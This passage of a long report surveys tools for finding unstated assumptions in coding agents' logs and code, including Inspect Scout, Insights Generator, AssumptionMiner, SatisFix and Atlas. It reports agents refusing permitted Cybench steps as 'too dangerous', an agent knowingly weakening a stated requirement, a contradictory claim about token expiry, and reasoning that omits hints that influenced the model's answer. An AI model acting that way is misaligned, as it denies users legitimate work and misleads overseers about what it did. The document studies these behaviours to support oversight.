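BOBA-Bench is particularly unsuited to measuring this, because its specifications are meant to leave little unspecified. Models from three families checked each specification against the hidden tests, and other models rewrote it until all three agreed it was specific enough. Cuadron and Gupta themselves say the benchmark measures correctness on fixed tests rather than what a user intended.

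The 53 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would notice an implicit assumption. Noticing might be easier than judging correctness, since the reviewer only has to report that the code uses MD5 and that the request didn't ask for it. It might also be harder, because a reviewer that would have made the same choice may not identify it as an assumption. The GPT models' leniency towards their own mistakes makes this a real concern.

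The paper comes closest to counting assumptions in its analysis of why requests failed. In one chart, "unverified assumptions" account for 19 per cent of new failures, but in a table based on an earlier stage of the labelling, they fall within a mixed category that makes up only 4 per cent. Language models assigned these labels, and in an earlier round two of them chose the same label in only 55 per cent of cases. Even a reliable count would include only assumptions that made one of the developers' hidden tests fail.

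## What can be learned from an agent's logs, and what do they leave out?

One agent in BOBA-Bench broke cleo's decorators because it assumed that no earlier behaviour needed preserving, and it wrote that assumption in its log. A developer who read the log in time could have corrected the assumption. Few people will read a whole log in case it contains a mistaken assumption, but they can use a scanner, which is a program that searches logs for a defined kind of event. A scanner can find only what is in the log, though, and agents don't write down every assumption they make.

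### Importing logs into Inspect Scout

Inspect Scout, first released in December 2025, is an open-source Python package for scanning logs. Meridian Labs worked with UK AISI to build it on Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. DepScope, an index of software packages, lists it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Its ready-made scanners check for problems in evaluations, such as an agent that refuses a task or tries to call a missing tool. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs Scout scanners on its evaluation results, according to its *Running Scans*.

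Developers can use the same package on everyday work. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists Claude Code among the supported sources, along with several services that record model calls, such as LangSmith and Arize Phoenix. For other sources, a developer writes a short converter. According to Meridian Labs' *Importing Transcripts*, the converter must, most importantly, supply an identifier and the messages.

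The command `scout import claude_code` copies Claude Code sessions from the developer's machine and turns each conversation into one log. If the agent planned in one session and carried out the plan in another, Scout joins the two, according to Meridian Labs' *Sources*. Joining them helps with finding assumptions, because an agent may choose MD5 hashing in the plan and not mention it again.

It's best to import sessions soon after they end, because Claude Code deletes old ones. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* reports that 330 of the 345 sessions listed in one prompt history had no log left.

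Scout also leaves out system messages by default when it shows a log to a model. If the agent chose MD5 because the system prompt told it to avoid new dependencies, a scanner without this instruction will count the choice as the agent's mistake. A developer looking for assumptions should include system messages if the log contains them.

### From a question to a finding

Scout's simplest scanners search for fixed words or patterns. A search for "I'll assume" costs almost nothing and finds some of the assumptions that an agent announces. For anything subtler, the developer writes a question for a language model. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* shows how Scout handles it:

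1. Scout numbers the messages in the log (M1, M2 and so on) and puts them in a prompt between two markers.
2. It adds the developer's question and a description of the answer format, such as yes or no, a number, a category or a set of named fields.
3. The model explains its assessment, cites the relevant messages by number, and gives its answer.
4. Scout stores the answer with the explanation and turns the message numbers into links, so a reviewer can click through to the evidence.

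If a log doesn't fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), Scout splits it into segments that each fill at most 80 per cent of the window. The model answers the question for each segment, and Scout combines the answers. According to Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent*, the default rule for combining them depends on the answer format. For a yes-or-no question, the combined answer is yes if the answer for any segment is yes. For numbers, Scout takes the average. For an answer with named fields, it keeps only the result from the last segment.

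Under that last rule, a detailed list of assumptions from a long run could omit everything the scanner found before the final segment, unless the developer chooses another rule. Splitting can also cause false alarms. If the agent assumes early on that the login system will run on one server, and the user confirms this two segments later, a model that reads only the early segment will report an unconfirmed assumption.

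Sub-agents cause a similar problem. Coding agents often hand part of a job to another agent, and Scout can scan each agent's conversation separately. But a sub-agent's conversation may include the main agent's instructions and not the user's request. If the main agent told the sub-agent to hash passwords with MD5, the scanner could treat MD5 as requested, even if the user never mentioned it.

### A published example: finding refusals

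In April 2026, researchers from UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR, Meridian Labs and several other institutions published a guide to log analysis. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend this order of work:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Collect the logs in a database.
3. Read some of them.
4. Turn the general question into one about signals that a scanner could detect.
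5. Build the scanner.
6. Check its results against human labels.
7. Use the results.

In the guide's running example, the researchers had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and the scores were lower than they expected. They read some of the failed runs and found that agents had refused to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these runs but missed refusals that were worded differently. So they wrote a scanner that used a model to sort the logs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In early tests, the scanner sometimes carried on with the security challenge instead of grading the log, so they had to make its instructions more explicit.

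Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 for separating refusals from other runs, and 99.0 per cent accuracy across the four categories. The guide names GPT-5 as the scanning model but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it's unclear which model achieved it. The team then used what they learned from the validation set to rewrite the definition of an indirect refusal, and tested the new scanner against the same labels. A score from that second test would overstate the scanner's accuracy, because they had already adjusted it to those logs.

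A scanner for assumptions would probably do worse. The guide calls refusal "relatively objective", and one researcher could label the runs alone. Deciding whether an agent had enough evidence for a belief takes more judgement, and two careful people could disagree.

### A scanner for unconfirmed facts

Webber's first category, an assumption the agent took as fact without checking, is specific enough to write a scanner for. The code below sketches one in Scout.

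```python
from typing import Literal
from pydantic import BaseModel, Field
from inspect_scout import AnswerStructured, llm_scanner, scanner

QUESTION = """
What did the agent treat as fact without confirmation?
Include beliefs about the user's needs, the project and its environment.
A belief is confirmed if the user stated it, or if a file, command or
test in the transcript showed it before the agent relied on it.
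Leave out any belief that would not have changed the result if false.
Only report on the transcript. Do not continue the agent's task.
"""

class Unconfirmed(BaseModel):
    reason: str = Field(alias="explanation", description=
        "Why the belief is unconfirmed, citing message numbers")
    belief: str = Field(description="What the agent took as fact")
    alternative: str = Field(description=
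        "What the agent should have done if the belief were false")
    basis: Literal["written", "inferred"] = Field(alias="label",
        description="Did the agent write the belief, or do its "
                    "actions imply it?")

@scanner(messages="all")
def unconfirmed_facts():
    return llm_scanner(question=QUESTION,
                       answer=AnswerStructured(type=list[Unconfirmed]))
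```

The line about beliefs that wouldn't have changed the result comes from Wu's definition and should keep out trivial ones. The last line of the question guards against the fault Dubois and colleagues encountered. The model has to give its reason before naming the belief because the guide recommends asking for an explanation before a verdict. A finished version would also include examples of what does and doesn't count.

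For the login run, the scanner should report that the agent's actions imply it believed the system would run on a single server, and that without that belief it should have kept sessions in a shared database. The scanner might not report the use of MD5, since the agent may have chosen it without believing anything false about the project. In Webber's list, such a choice is an implicit decision, which the scanner needs a separate question to detect.

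To find out whether the scanner works, someone has to read a sample of logs and mark the unconfirmed beliefs by hand. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Log (illustrative) | Beliefs a person marked | Findings the scanner reported | Findings that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 6 | 3 |
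| Total | 16 | 20 | 12 |

Precision, the share of findings that are right, is 12/20 = 0.60. Recall, the share of marked beliefs that the scanner found, is 12/16 = 0.75. F1, their harmonic mean, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. A developer using this scanner would have to dismiss two of every five findings and would miss a quarter of the marked beliefs.

The scores are quite different if the question is only whether a log contains any unconfirmed belief. The person would answer yes for five of the six logs, and the scanner for all six. Recall is then 5/5 = 1.00 and precision 5/6 = 0.83. Scout's summary shows balanced accuracy, which Meridian Labs' *Workflow* defines as the average of recall and specificity (the share of clean logs that the scanner does not flag). The scanner flagged log C, the only clean one, so its specificity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50,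 no better than guessing.

This difference affects anyone who relies on Scout's built-in validation. Since a change in January, validating by label a scanner that returns several findings per log checks only whether at least one finding has a given label, according to Scout's release notes (Meridian Labs, 2026). In the sketch, label validation could confirm that a log contains a "written" belief, but not that the scanner identified the right one. To check that, the developer would have to match individual findings by hand, as in the table.

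Scout lets a person add labels while looking at the scanner's results. This is convenient, but according to the guide, labellers should ideally not see those results, because they may be inclined to agree with them. Labellers also need to read logs in which the scanner found nothing, to find what it missed. Even then, an assumption that both the labellers and the scanner miss won't lower the score.

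### Testing a pattern across many logs

A scanner checks logs for something the user has already specified. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that also works out what to look for, using three kinds of agent. Scouts read a sample of logs and propose hypotheses about how the logged agents behave. Each Investigator tests one hypothesis by having a model extract the relevant feature from every log and then comparing groups, such as successful and failed runs. An Orchestrator decides which hypotheses to pursue and writes a report on the confirmed ones. For each finding, the report gives the pattern's frequency and cites the logs that support it.

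In one example, an agent used Python and answered wrongly in 112 runs on difficult academic questions. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its answer in 19 runs, but none of those checks exposed the mistake because they tested only the calculation. In effect, the system had found that these agents kept assuming their model was right and never questioned it.

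Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports help people improve an agent. They gave professional engineers a report and 90 minutes to improve the harness of a spreadsheet agent. The unmodified agent passed 27.0 per cent of the test tasks. The average was 43.2 per cent for the six engineers who had a report by Claude Code with sub-agents and 57.4 per cent for the six who had one from Insights Generator, a statistically significant difference. On a harder benchmark with eight people per group, the unmodified agent scored 19.4 per cent. The two groups scored 18.4 and 20.5 per cent respectively, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

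These results are encouraging, but every group of engineers had a report, so we can't tell how much of the improvement they would have made without one. An automated version of the spreadsheet test suggests they could have made much of it. A coding agent that saw neither logs nor a report raised the pass rate from a little over 40 per cent to 78, and one with reports from Insights Generator reached 84. The human study also compares only one report from each system, because everyone in a group read the same one.

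Twelve experts scored individual findings without knowing which system had produced them, and the two systems' averages were almost identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts hardly agreed with one another, so people who label assumptions by hand may also disagree.

An analysis cost about $44 on average for two of the benchmarks and $174 per round for the one with the longest logs. With GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, the cost was $8 to $19.

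This approach helps with assumptions mainly by counting how often an agent makes them. If an agent assumes a single server in 60 of 80 runs, the developer should probably put the number of servers in its standing instructions. But comparing successful and failed runs won't reveal an assumption the agent makes every time, because both groups contain it. A report about patterns is also unlikely to include a serious assumption that occurs only once.

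### Tools that display logs and tools that interpret them

Langfuse and Arize Phoenix mainly record and display logs. They show each model call and tool call in order, usually as a tree, with its inputs, outputs, timing and cost. This makes it much easier to find the message in which the agent wrote auth.py, but the reader still has to notice the use of MD5. Both tools can also run model-based checks if a developer sets them up.

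Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, automates more of the interpretation. It uses language models to summarise, group and search logs, as Manglik and colleagues describe. A developer can record runs with it directly or import logs from Inspect, according to Transluce's *Inspect*. A Scout scanner is useful for answering the same question about every log, so Docent is better suited to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

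Users can combine the two kinds of tool. Scout can read Phoenix's records directly and treats each one as a log. Scout's list of supported sources doesn't include Langfuse, so a Langfuse user would need to write a converter.

The tools' licences differ in how open they are. As of 2025, most of Langfuse's code was under the MIT licence, with a commercial licence for some enterprise features. Phoenix used the Elastic License 2.0, which lets people read, change and run the code but not offer it to others as a hosted service. Under the usual definition, Phoenix is therefore source-available rather than open source. Projects do change their licences, so a company installing any of these tools, including Docent, should read the licence file for that version.

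### Considering the right choice and dropping it

Some assumptions are plain to see in a log because the agent wrote out its reasoning. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, study a case in which this reasoning is especially revealing. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. An agent commits specification satisficing on a requirement if

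1. it considers a choice that meets the requirement,
2. it commits to another choice that it has considered and that does not meet the requirement, and
3. it accepts that choice, because of some premise that doesn't follow from the task description.

One example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to handle input in which some fields fail to convert. The library should keep the good fields, record the failures, and provide a `refine` method that repairs the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields". Suppose a customer's name converts correctly but their age doesn't. If the new data contains both a valid age and a different name, `refine` should change only the age.

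The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to failed fields, which would have been correct. But a failed field that the new data didn't cover would then have lost its original error message, and the agent was trying to keep those messages, though nobody had asked it to. It chose to merge all the old and new input instead, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of 69 tests.

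In Webber's terms, this is an intention override, since the task stated what the user wanted. But the agent found the override acceptable because of an unstated premise, and a reviewer needs to see that premise. Someone who read only the code would find a merge and have to work out what was wrong with it. The log contains the better option, the agent's doubt, and the reinterpretation that resolved the doubt.

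Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, gets the agent to report such choices just before it writes code. The agent receives a message, supposedly from the task's maintainers, saying that they may revise the description. The message asks where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it plans to do and why. The agent thus answers as an adviser, without having to admit a mistake. The next message explains that the maintainers didn't send the first one and that the task hasn't changed. The agent then has to check each choice against the task description before it continues.

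The researchers analysed the reports from 113 long programming tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 cases of specification satisficing in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105 tasks.

| Reason the agent gave | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
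| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

The second reason, which was DeepSeek's most common, is an ordinary assumption about how people will use the software. However, these numbers come from answers to a leading question, not from logs of undisturbed runs, and they include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two language models labelled the reports, and a researcher checked only those on which the models disagreed.

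SatisFix raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3 to 50.2 per cent, averaged over four runs. In a single run without the adviser role, the researchers asked the agent directly whether it had departed from a requirement, and the rate was 43.4 per cent, the same as with no intervention. With the role, it was 49.6 per cent. The difference is only about seven tasks, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that the wording of the question matters a lot. A short answer to "Did you make any assumptions?" shouldn't reassure a developer much.

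The method also puts the agent's reasons in an ordinary reply, which the harness can log even if the provider hides the model's reasoning. A developer could try a truthful version by telling the agent they are willing to revise the request, but Wang and Zhang didn't test whether that works as well.

### Missing and misleading reasoning

In the cattrs example, the researchers could quote the agent's reasoning because DeepSeek's model makes it available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released summaries instead of the full reasoning for some of their models, and a summary could easily drop a remark like "arguably not 'preserving'". Even OpenAI's own Auto-review works without the main agent's hidden reasoning, and developers who scan Codex logs don't have it either.

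Since April 2026, Scout has marked whether a passage is full reasoning, a summary, or reasoning that the provider has redacted. This lets the scanning model distinguish an agent that gave no reason from one whose reason is missing from the log, but Scout can't recover the missing text.

A complete record of a model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and examined the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026.

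When an agent uses MD5 because much of the code it learned from did so, it may never make a decision that its reasoning could describe. In that respect an assumption differs from a planted hint, but the experiment still shows why reasoning that mentions no assumption is weak evidence that the agent made none. Reviewers can check the assumptions that the reasoning does state.

Scout has a setting that removes written reasoning from the model's input, so developers can measure how much their scanner depends on it. Running the unconfirmed-facts scanner on the same logs with and without reasoning would show which findings disappear. If most do, the scanner will probably perform much worse with a provider that withholds reasoning.

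### Written, inferred or absent

A scanner can read an assumption directly from the log if the agent wrote it down, as with the reinterpretation in cattrs and the remark about cleo's decorators. Finding such assumptions takes little knowledge of the project, because the agent has already identified the choice and often the alternative. But the scanner can find them only if the provider releases the text.

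More often, a reviewer has to infer the assumption from what the agent did. The log shows that the agent called MD5, used a 30-day cut-off for "old" records and kept sessions in memory, whether or not it explained why. To recognize these as choices, the scanning model has to find an alternative that the request didn't rule out. Like any reviewer, it may miss a choice that it would have made itself. Such a finding shows that the code depends on a condition, such as there being only one server, but not that the agent considered that condition.

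An omission, such as the missing expiry time for session tokens, doesn't appear in any message. A scanner can still catch it if the developer supplies a checklist with questions such as "Does anything in this run set an expiry time for sessions?" The checklist has to come from someone who knows what a login system needs, and it won't cover omissions that nobody anticipated.

Some assumptions leave no trace in the log. Suppose the company plans to move every employee to a single sign-on system next month, and the developer forgot to mention it. The agent builds a password login, as the prompt asked, and every file, test and line of reasoning is consistent with that request. No scanner could find the problem in the log, but a person who knew about the plan would see it as soon as they read that the agent had built a password login.

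## Which tools extract the assumptions themselves?

Most of the software covered so far needs adapting before it can report assumptions. A few tools are built to list them, and the best documented is AssumptionMiner, an open-source package for finished code that Wu published in July 2026. Webber's Spyder works on agents' logs, but he has kept it private. As of October 2026, few public tools listed the unstated decisions in an agent's sessions, and most related projects recorded decisions that somebody had already noticed.

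### How AssumptionMiner works

For the login prompt, the process goes like this:

1. A model writes the code, or the developer loads a file that already exists.
2. A model reads the prompt and the code together. Its instructions are to list every design decision that the prompt didn't require, name at least one realistic alternative for each, and return the list as structured records.
3. The program links each record to lines of code. It parses the code, picks out the kinds of statement that suit the record's category, and keeps those that contain a word from the record's description or alternatives. If a matching block is long, the program narrows it to the lines with the matching words.
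4. The developer reviews the records on a web page, with the code on one side and a card for each assumption on the other. Hovering over a card highlights its lines. The developer can accept, reject or edit each assumption.
5. When the developer changes MD5 to bcrypt and presses "Regenerate", a model gets the linked lines, five lines of context on either side, and the old and new assumptions. The program puts the rewritten lines back and leaves the rest of the file alone.

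The record for the MD5 line might look like this (the values are illustrative):

```json
{
  "id": "A1",
  "category": "T6",
  "description": "Passwords are hashed with MD5",
  "rationale": "MD5 comes with Python and needs no extra package",
  "alternatives": ["bcrypt"],
  "code_refs": [{"file": "auth.py", "start_line": 5, "end_line": 6}],
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "severity": "high"
}
```

The severity determines whether the card is red, amber or green. The extracting model assigns the severity itself, and none of Wu's experiments tests whether its ratings are correct.

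Every record belongs to one of six categories. Wu developed them from 30 samples of generated code and counted how often each occurred in a benchmark of 180 tasks.

| Category | Example | Share of tasks with at least one (%) | Assumptions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation (T1) | The list passed to the function isn't empty | 86 | 203 |
| Data format (T2) | The session token is a plain random identifier | 75 | 143 |
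| Error policy (T3) | Three failed logins raise a bare exception | 81 | 166 |
| Persistence (T4) | Sessions live in the program's memory | 4 | 8 |
| Performance (T5) | The program searches its records one by one | 76 | 151 |
| Security (T6) | Passwords are hashed with MD5 | 3 | 5 |

### Reading the result, not the reasoning

AssumptionMiner's published algorithm extracts assumptions in a separate model call that takes the prompt and the finished code as input, although Wu describes the tool as producing the code and the list of assumptions in a single step. The extractor therefore has to infer the coding model's choices without access to how the model made them, so the "rationale" field, which is supposed to explain each choice, is a guess.

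The extractor doesn't need the agent's reasoning, so it works even when the provider hides that reasoning. A developer could run the package on a file written by any agent, including a closed one such as Claude Code.

But the extractor may report a project convention as an assumption unless the developer supplies the relevant file as context, and it can't find choices that don't appear in the code. The package also handles only one piece of code at a time, and Wu leaves multi-file projects to future work.

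### What the scores mean

The benchmark contains 676 assumptions. Wu wrote 30 of its tasks and took the other 150 from HumanEval and MBPP, two older collections of short Python exercises. GPT-4o produced the reference list of assumptions for every task, using the same prompt as the extractor.

Wu scored the extractors in two ways. Under the lenient rule, a finding counts as correct if the reference list for that task has an unmatched assumption in the same category. Under the strict rule, the finding and the assumption must also refer to the same decision.

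| Extractor | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which also wrote the reference list | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Ensemble of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Code comments only, without a model | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Hand-written code patterns, without a model | 0.081 | 0.019 |

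The ensemble made 689 predictions. Since F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the predictions and reference assumptions combined, the matches can be worked out:

- same category: 0.816 × (689 + 676) / 2 ≈ 557;
- same decision: 0.662 × (689 + 676) / 2 ≈ 452.

About 237 of the 689 findings concerned a decision that wasn't on the reference list, and about 224 of the 676 listed assumptions were missing from the findings, roughly one in three in each case.

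The strict score is the better measure, because the category score rewards guessing. Four categories each occur in at least three-quarters of the tasks, so a program could ignore the code and report one assumption from each of those four for every task. Based on the shares in the category table, about 572 of its 720 predictions would match, giving an F1 of 2 × 572 / (720 + 676) = 0.82, the same as the ensemble's.

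The ensemble's design is also odd because, as printed in the paper, it keeps at most one assumption per category for each task. Code that hashes passwords with MD5 and allows unlimited login attempts makes two security assumptions, and the ensemble would discard one of them. Wu also had to reconstruct the ensemble's descriptions to score them under the strict rule. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on its own scores almost as well and is simpler to run.

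Even the strict score is approximate. It relies on a program that measures how similar two descriptions are, with a cut-off chosen to fit 30 hand-labelled pairs. At the best cut-off, the program agreed with the labels on 24 of the 30.

A more serious problem is that these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. If Qwen finds a real assumption that GPT-4o overlooked, the benchmark counts it as an error. Two developers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, checked the 111 assumptions GPT-4o had listed for the 30 new tasks and kept 109. This suggests that the listed assumptions are mostly sound, but the developers were not asked to search the code for missing ones. Nobody checked the other 150 tasks by hand. The share of all assumptions in the code that the tool finds is therefore unknown and could be well below two-thirds.

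Wu also compared ways of asking in a preliminary trial on the 30 new tasks. The structured prompt scored 0.59, and a plain request to list assumptions scored 0.41. Questions that the model would have asked before coding scored 0.37 when matched against the choices in the code. The structured prompt had an advantage because GPT-4o had used it to write the reference list. Still, the 0.37 score supports the suspicion that early questions overlap only partly with actual choices.

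### Security and storage

Only 13 of the 676 assumptions in AssumptionMiner's benchmark concern security or persistence, so it contains very few dangerous choices like the one in the login example. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found three of the five security assumptions and made four false reports (recall 0.6, precision 0.43). DeepSeek found four and made six false reports. Five assumptions are too few to support much of a conclusion, but these results give no reason to trust the tool with security.

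Two of the mistakes Wu describes would matter in the login run. One extractor missed the line `users = {}`, which creates an empty store in memory, because nothing in the line's wording suggests storage. A developer reading that extractor's list wouldn't learn that a restart erases the users. Another extractor reported that tokens expire after an hour when the code had no expiry. A false finding like this is worse than a missed one, because it would reassure a developer who was worried about expiry. Wu suggests requiring the extractor to quote evidence from the code before it reports a security assumption, which seems sensible for the other categories too.

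### From an assumption to its lines, and back

Wu also measured how well the program finds the right lines for the 109 checked assumptions. A link counts as correct if the predicted and reference regions share at least half of the lines they cover together. The standard method got 56.9 per cent right, slightly fewer than a plain keyword search (60.6 per cent), although its regions fitted more closely on average. Having Qwen2.5-Coder-32B choose the lines raised this to 64.2 per cent but required another model call for each assumption. Most reference regions are a single line, which makes them hard to match, but a developer who hovers over a card will often see the wrong lines or too many.

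The links matter more when the program rewrites code. Wu took the most severe assumption in each of the 180 tasks, replaced it with its first alternative, and compared AssumptionMiner's regeneration with three other ways to make the change. The edit distance below is the share of characters that differ between the old and new versions.

| Method | Edit distance | Revised code that compiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
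| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3 |
| Give a model the whole code and ask for the change | 0.306 | 100 |
| Generate the function again with the new assumption | 0.549 | 100 |
| Rewrite the prompt and start again | 0.574 | 100 |

Changing only the linked lines kept the edits small, but one in six revised programs didn't compile. Wu attributes most of these failures to edits that affect each other. For example, when the login code switches from MD5 to bcrypt, the part that returns False for a wrong password may no longer fit the new hashing code, and the tool doesn't update it. A small edit may also change the wrong lines. Wu checked only whether the revised code compiled, not whether it did what the developer had chosen.

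For now, the list of assumptions is more useful than the regeneration. A developer who finds MD5 on it would do better to tell the coding agent to use bcrypt and then run the tests.

No developers tried the interface in a study, and Wu leaves open whether it improves their decisions. The benchmark's Python programs average 10.7 lines, and the models tested date from 2024. Current models would probably extract more assumptions, but real code changes are much longer. At the benchmark's rate of 3.8 assumptions per 10.7 lines, a 300-line change would contain more than 100. The true number may be lower, because some choices in a long program are made once and reused, but a developer would still need good severity labels to get through the list.

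### Asking about the request instead of the code

An extractor's success depends heavily on the question it is asked. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) built 40 small tasks, each with one deliberate gap, such as whether "the n-th term" counts from zero or one. Each task had two reference programs that differed only on that point. In one test, a model saw the specification, the tests and the finished code, and had to say where the code might differ from what the user meant. It named the gap in only 4 of 30 reviews. When the model examined the requirement instead, it named the gap in all 30.

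This problem may not affect AssumptionMiner, even though it also reads finished code. Its prompt has the model list every decision that the request didn't require, rather than places where the code might be wrong. This is closer to Mitsui's more successful question.

The reviews of the requirement found the deliberate gap every time, but they also raised many other points. They listed a median of seven points, and only 17.3 per cent of all points concerned the gap. The rest may have been real ambiguities too, but a developer would have to read them all. The experiment is small, with three reviews of each of ten tasks.

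Mitsui, an independent researcher, proposes to filter such a list by running code:

1. A model names the points that the requirement leaves open.
2. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point.
3. The system looks for an input on which the two programs give different results, and drops any input that doesn't separate them.
4. A person sees the input and both results, and chooses one.

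The output is a "decision pin", made up of the named point, the input and the chosen result. For a function that returns the n-th even number starting from 2, the person might see that an input of 1 gives either 2 or 4. Choosing between those results is quicker than answering a question about indexing conventions. The two models in the main experiment found an input that separated the reference programs for 92.5 per cent of the gaps, and produced a pin for the intended decision in 85 and 90 per cent of tasks respectively.

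Mitsui has a good reason for building the two programs deliberately. ClarifyGPT relies on differences between repeated attempts, but Richter and Papadakis, whom Mitsui cites, found that a model asked repeatedly tends to settle on one reading. Mixing models should help somewhat. In another benchmark that Mitsui cites, programs written for ambiguous requests behaved differently on 28 per cent of inputs when they came from one model and 57 per cent when they came from different models.

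Pins would suit some of the login choices better than others. For token expiry, the system could show that a token from last year still works in one version and fails in the other. For MD5 and bcrypt, it could show only two meaningless strings, so the developer would need an explanation of why bcrypt is safer. The method also relies on a model to identify each gap first, so a choice the model doesn't identify never gets a pin.

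Ordinary tests are a poor substitute. Mitsui had three models generate 600 test suites from the same requirements, and 42.7 per cent had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

### Spyder

Webber's Spyder starts from a harness's logs, so it can use evidence that doesn't appear in the code. It sorts its findings by project and harness, and labels each with one of seven types. Five match the list in his post, covered earlier in the table of login cases. The other two are rule violations and contradictions. In the login run, using MD5 when the project's settings call for bcrypt would be a rule violation. A contradiction might be the agent saying in its final message that tokens expire when it has written none that do.

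For each finding, Spyder explains what happened, quotes evidence from the agent's turns, describes the effect of the decision and suggests an action. The developer approves or rejects the finding and can give a reason. Webber reports that later runs use these answers to learn which types of assumption he accepts.

This design suits agents better than AssumptionMiner's in two respects. It covers whole sessions instead of single functions, and a log lets a reader see that an agent skipped a test or ignored a standing instruction. However, Webber describes no link from a finding to lines of code and doesn't list alternatives among the design's parts. His post also doesn't make clear what "reject" means. A developer who rejects the finding about MD5 might mean that the agent didn't make that choice, or that the choice is unacceptable. A tool that learns from the answers has to ask about these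 separately, or it may learn to stop mentioning the choices that the developer objects to.

Outsiders can't check any of this. Webber calls Spyder the most useful of three approaches he tried at home, but he gives no error rates, sample findings or count of the findings he rejected. He wrote that he might publish it as a separate tool if enough people were interested, but there was no sign of a release by early October 2026.

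### Other records of an agent's decisions

The public tool most similar to Spyder seems to be *extract why*, a command-line program that searches Claude and Codex logs for the reasons behind code changes. It can include commit messages and the surrounding conversation, and it prints a structured summary that a developer can turn into a project document. This should work well for choices that the agent discussed. But if an agent used MD5 without comment, the program has no stated reason to extract, so the summary is likely to omit that choice.

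Researchers who use agents have the same problem as developers, often with longer runs. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers, all of whom had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set a sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that a single wrong if-statement had invalidated an entire experiment, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

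The Atlas system shows a finished research run as a tree with the goal at its root. The branches are the directions that the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with a recorded reason for each one it ruled out. Users can go from a paper or an experiment back to the decision that produced it. In one study, 14 researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard chat workspace. They reported that decisions were clearer and the work less demanding in Atlas. These impressions don't measure how many hidden assumptions the researchers found.

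The scenario that Suh and colleagues use to present Atlas illustrates how a tree of this kind can show an agent's large decisions clearly but miss a small assumption that threatens the finding. A researcher sees at once that the agent ruled out one line of enquiry, and why. But the agent also scored answers by exact match, so a correct answer in different words would count as wrong. The researcher finds this out only by opening the experiment and reading its code.

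Other systems record decisions before the work begins. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for the VS Code editor that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature. The answers go into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and the system generates a set of tests for each answer. In a study of 14 programmers, participants' understanding of the code matched the actual code more closely with Aporia than with an ordinary planning agent. This is better evidence than exists for AssumptionMiner or Spyder, because the study measured what people understood. But Aporia doesn't extract the choices that the agent makes later without asking.

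An earlier system, Pail, identified decisions that the model had made implicitly, tracked requirements and asked design questions. According to Kasibatla and colleagues, it spread this information over four views, and its users struggled with the amount of it. Aporia's designers ran into the same problem in early trials and settled on showing five questions at a time. AssumptionMiner shows a card for every choice, so it could easily have this problem on a program of realistic size.

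*Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that requires the agent to list its own assumptions. Before deriving anything, the agent must record how it reads the problem, including its definitions and conventions. Each later step that depends on one of these choices must refer to its entry, so a researcher can trace what would change if the entry were wrong. A verifier also looks for assumptions that the agent used or strengthened without recording them. Coding agents could use the same kind of references between steps in place of AssumptionMiner's code links, which rely on a keyword search. According to the paper, the system may still fail to recognise a choice it has made, which leaves no entry to examine.

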